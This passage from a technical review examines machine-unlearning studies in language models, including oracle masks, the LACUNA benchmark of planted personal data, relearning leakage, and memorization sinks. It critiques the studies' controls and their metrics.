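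The lack of a significant difference across five seeds doesn't prove that the masks are equivalent, and Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test like the one Habbati and colleagues used. For WGA on LLaMA, results varied enough between seeds that the oracle mask could have a true advantage of about 0.03. Still, the largest difference between average areas was 0.007, whereas changing the objective changed the area by more than 0.1. If location matters for this outcome, it matters much less than the choice of objective.

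The tie is surprising because the oracle mask allowed a perfect solution. The model before unlearning differs from the retrained reference only in the planted vectors, so restoring their earlier values would produce the reference exactly. The four objectives didn't reach this solution because they train on outputs or internal activity and contain no information about the earlier values.

Lee and colleagues tried to supply some of that information by training the feed-forward layers to reproduce the outputs of the same layers in the reference model. This would be impossible in practice, because anyone who had the reference model would not need unlearning. On LLaMA, updating randomly chosen vectors still matched the reference model about as well as updating the planted ones. They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to succeed.

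That conclusion depends on what counts as success. In the random runs, the planted vectors kept exactly the values they had after learning the forget set. Everything the model had learned about the forgotten authors was still there, and changes elsewhere only stopped it from reaching the output. Since the two masks scored the same, the measures must not detect whether the planted content is still in place. A relearning test might have distinguished the masks, but Lee and colleagues did not run one.

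### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues released LACUNA in July 2026. To build it, they planted the details of invented people in two language models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, and stored the details to be forgotten in different weights from the details to be retained.

The 1,200 profiles of invented people were divided into six groups, and each group was given its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Training then continued on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. A passage about someone in group three could change only group three's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups form the forget set and three the retain set, so each set has 15% of the eligible weights.

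Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorize the profiles to a usable degree. Even with 5%, they memorized clearly less than when training could change every weight. Boglioni and colleagues then used only profiles the model could recall, with 100 to forget and 100 to retain for each of four kinds of information: email address, phone number, birth city and driver's license.

Boglioni and colleagues measured a method's precision by whether it changed the weights in the forget set's mask more than other weights. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random weight inside the mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because there are several ways to score a change, they report the highest AUC for each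 method.

The paper compares three existing methods with a fourth, OracleGrad. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no reference model and updates all the weights. AlphaEdit is an editing method that changes a few feed-forward layers, chosen using earlier causal tracing. MemFlex selects modules by their gradients. OracleGrad uses gradient difference but can change only the weights in the forget set's mask. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. Memorization is the percentage of answer tokens the model gets right, and the last column gives the change in accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

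| Method | AUC | Memorization, forget set | Memorization, retain set | Change on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −6 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 | −18 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 | +2 |

The precision scores hardly varied between kinds of information or model sizes. They ranged from 0.500 to 0.501 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, from 0.512 to 0.516 for SimNPO, and from 0.910 to 0.915 for OracleGrad.

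Forgetting varied much more. For phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licenses in the 1B model, MemFlex reduced memorization at least as much as OracleGrad did, with a precision no better than chance. In the 7B model, the two methods reduced memorization by similar amounts for all four kinds of information. But MemFlex damaged the model's confidence more. In the 7B model, it left the average probability of the retained answers at 25% or less, compared with over 99% for OracleGrad, even though the model still gave those answers.

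### What the precision score can detect

OracleGrad has high precision by construction, since it can only change weights inside the mask. The score falls short of 1, probably because some of those weights didn't change. If 17% of the weights inside the mask stayed the same, they would tie with the frozen weights outside it, and the AUC would be 0.915.

The low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. The masks scatter the planted weights evenly over every matrix, so each module contains about the same share of them. MemFlex chooses whole modules, and no choice of modules could score much above 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the modules that MemFlex and AlphaEdit had edited and found no improvement, but neither method tries to distinguish between weights within a module.

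Plain gradients would probably do badly here too. For a single token, the gradient of the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of the input and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss at the output. Neither factor depends on whether that particular weight was free to learn. If the experimenters chose the weight at random, its neighbors in the same row and column have gradients of about the same size. The planted weights could even have smaller gradients than their neighbors, because training has already adjusted them to fit the forget set. This is the problem of the frozen channel again, in which a weight that training never changed can have a large gradient.

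Whole value vectors are easier to find. Once training has changed $v_i$ to produce the words of a sentence, neuron $i$'s activation strongly affects those words, and integrated gradients measures that effect. This may be one reason Chang and colleagues' methods found planted neurons, while SimNPO's updates, which follow gradients, barely favored the planted weights. Boglioni and colleagues did not test SalUn, DEL or WAGLE on LACUNA, so their results don't show how well those methods would do.

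### Relearning after precise and imprecise unlearning

To see whether the forgotten details could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other invented people. They then asked about each forgotten person 200 times and counted how many of the 100 profiles leaked at least once.

For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles in both models. SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO was as resistant to leakage as OracleGrad, despite its precision of about 0.515. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, which Boglioni and colleagues describe as an isolated exception. The profiles that leaked after SimNPO and after OracleGrad were largely the same, so some details may be hard to remove by any method.

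Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But they report no results, in the main text or the appendices, for gradient difference with a random mask of the same size or with no mask. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective and tuning as well as its mask. For example, it ran for 200 epochs and MemFlex for 20. Its advantage could come from the objective, from changing only 15% of the weights, or from changing the right 15%.

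A random mask of the same size would contain about 15% of the forget set's weights and leave the other 85% at their planted values. If location matters, the random-mask version should leak clearly more than OracleGrad after the same amount of forgetting. Boglioni and colleagues have released the models and the masks, so other researchers could run the comparison.

### Why the two studies differ

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from a perfect mask, while Boglioni and colleagues report a large one. The experiments differ in at least four ways:

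| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retaining | Precision, outputs and leakage after more training |
| Location of retained facts | Anywhere in the model | Their own 15% of the weights |
| Unit of selection | Value vectors | Single weights |
| Control for the oracle mask | Random mask with the same objective | Other methods with other objectives |

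The location of the retained facts may matter most for the trade-off. In LACUNA, the oracle mask leaves the weights assigned to retained people unchanged. Lee and colleagues trained all of their models' parameters on the retained authors, including the vectors where they later planted the forgotten authors. The settings listed for the planting step also include a weight for the retain set, so the planted vectors were probably trained on retained answers again. Confining the update to those vectors therefore gave the retained facts no special protection.

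The two results don't contradict each other, because the choice of weights could hardly affect what a model outputs after unlearning but still affect how easily the old answers return. Lee and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether an oracle mask improves the trade-off, because they changed only the mask. Only LACUNA provides evidence on whether an oracle mask makes forgetting last, but it has no random mask for comparison, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

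### Confining memorization during training

Finding the right weights after training is difficult, so developers could instead decide in advance where a model will store sensitive data. Cloud and colleagues proposed *gradient routing* in 2024, which masks gradients during training so that chosen data can change only chosen parts of a network. *Selective gradient masking*, which Shilov and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the same principle to make whole capabilities removable. Boglioni and colleagues adapted both methods to plant their profiles. A developer who trains this way doesn't need influence scores later to choose which parameters to update, because the mask already determines where the data is stored.

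*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested whether deleting a part of a model known to store particular data is harmless. They trained a language model with 344 million parameters on short children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In each feed-forward layer, training on the repeated stories could change only a set of memorization neurons, and training on the other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

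This forced localization failed in two ways. Even with all its neurons active, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Silencing the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on.

The second failure happens because the memorization neurons stay active while the rest of the network trains. If one of them adds 0.3 to the small network's "cat" output for every photograph, the other neurons learn to produce 0.3 less. When a developer then silences the memorization neuron, the "cat" output is 0.3 too low for every photograph, even those unrelated to the memorized one. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

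For a simplified linear network, they prove a lower limit on the resulting error:

$$\lVert f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert\ \ge\ N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\lVert x\rVert$$

Here $f_d$ is the network after silencing, $\hat f$ is a network that never saw the memorized example, $N$ is the number of training steps since that example last appeared, $\gamma$ is the step size and $c$ depends on how similar the examples are. The factor $N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$ eventually shrinks as $N$ grows, although the main text describes a limit that keeps growing with $N$. With a step size of 0.01, the factor is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. The proof establishes that co-adaptation can occur, but the evidence that it gets worse with more training comes from the experiment.

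The solution, *memorization sinks*, resembles example-tied dropout. In the small model, all the stories share 70% of the feed-forward neurons, and the other 30% are sinks, each active only for certain stories. Because any one sink is usually off, the shared neurons can't rely on it. Other stories also rarely overwrite what a sink has learned, so memorized details build up there.

Silencing the sinks after training left a substantial part of the memorization in place. The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary one. Its loss on the repeated stories, which is close to zero in an ordinary model, rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on more varied text, silencing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated and new stories.

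The method requires a label that identifies every copy of a text. It still worked when 10% of the labels were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. Different texts also share sinks, because there are far fewer sinks than texts. Like Maini and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues did not test deleting only one person's data. They also did not test the method against deliberate attempts to extract the text, and left that for later work.

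### Planted and ordinary storage

Experimenters can use planted locations to test whether a method finds concentrated storage. The results don't show whether ordinary training concentrates storage, because the experimenters imposed the concentration themselves.

Ghosal and colleagues give some reason to think that ordinary training often does not. They applied two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, to two normally trained models, one that had memorized ordinary stories and one that had memorized stories followed by random strings of tokens. Integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively and with little damage, but had trouble removing the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the ordinary stories harmed the rest of the model more than removing the random strings did.

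They explain this with another simplified linear network. In this network, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and spreading a change over directions the network already uses can add less to this sum than storing it in a separate direction. For example, one change of size 1 adds 1 to the sum, while ten changes of size 0.1 together add only 0.1. The real network is not linear, and the proof needs several other assumptions, but the explanation fits the finding that natural text is harder to isolate than random strings.

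Planting also changes how a model learns. Chang and colleagues trained a few vectors on a single sentence, with no other text, until the loss was almost zero. Lee and colleagues chose to train 10% of the parameters because this worked about as well as training all of them, and they acknowledge their findings may not extend to models trained in the usual way. LACUNA is closer to ordinary training because it mixes the profiles with billions of tokens of general text. But its models needed at least 5% of the weights per group and still memorized less than unrestricted models, so without the masks they would probably have used more weights, or different ones.

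The mixture also has a drawback. Lee and colleagues froze every parameter outside the planted vectors while their models learned the forget set, so the frozen parameters have exactly zero parameter dependence on those data. In LACUNA, the other weights kept learning from general text while the planted weights were active. They may have co-adapted with the planted weights, as the neurons did in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment. If so, their final values would have been different without the profiles. The masks record only the weights that the profiles could change directly, so they may omit other weights that depend on the profiles.
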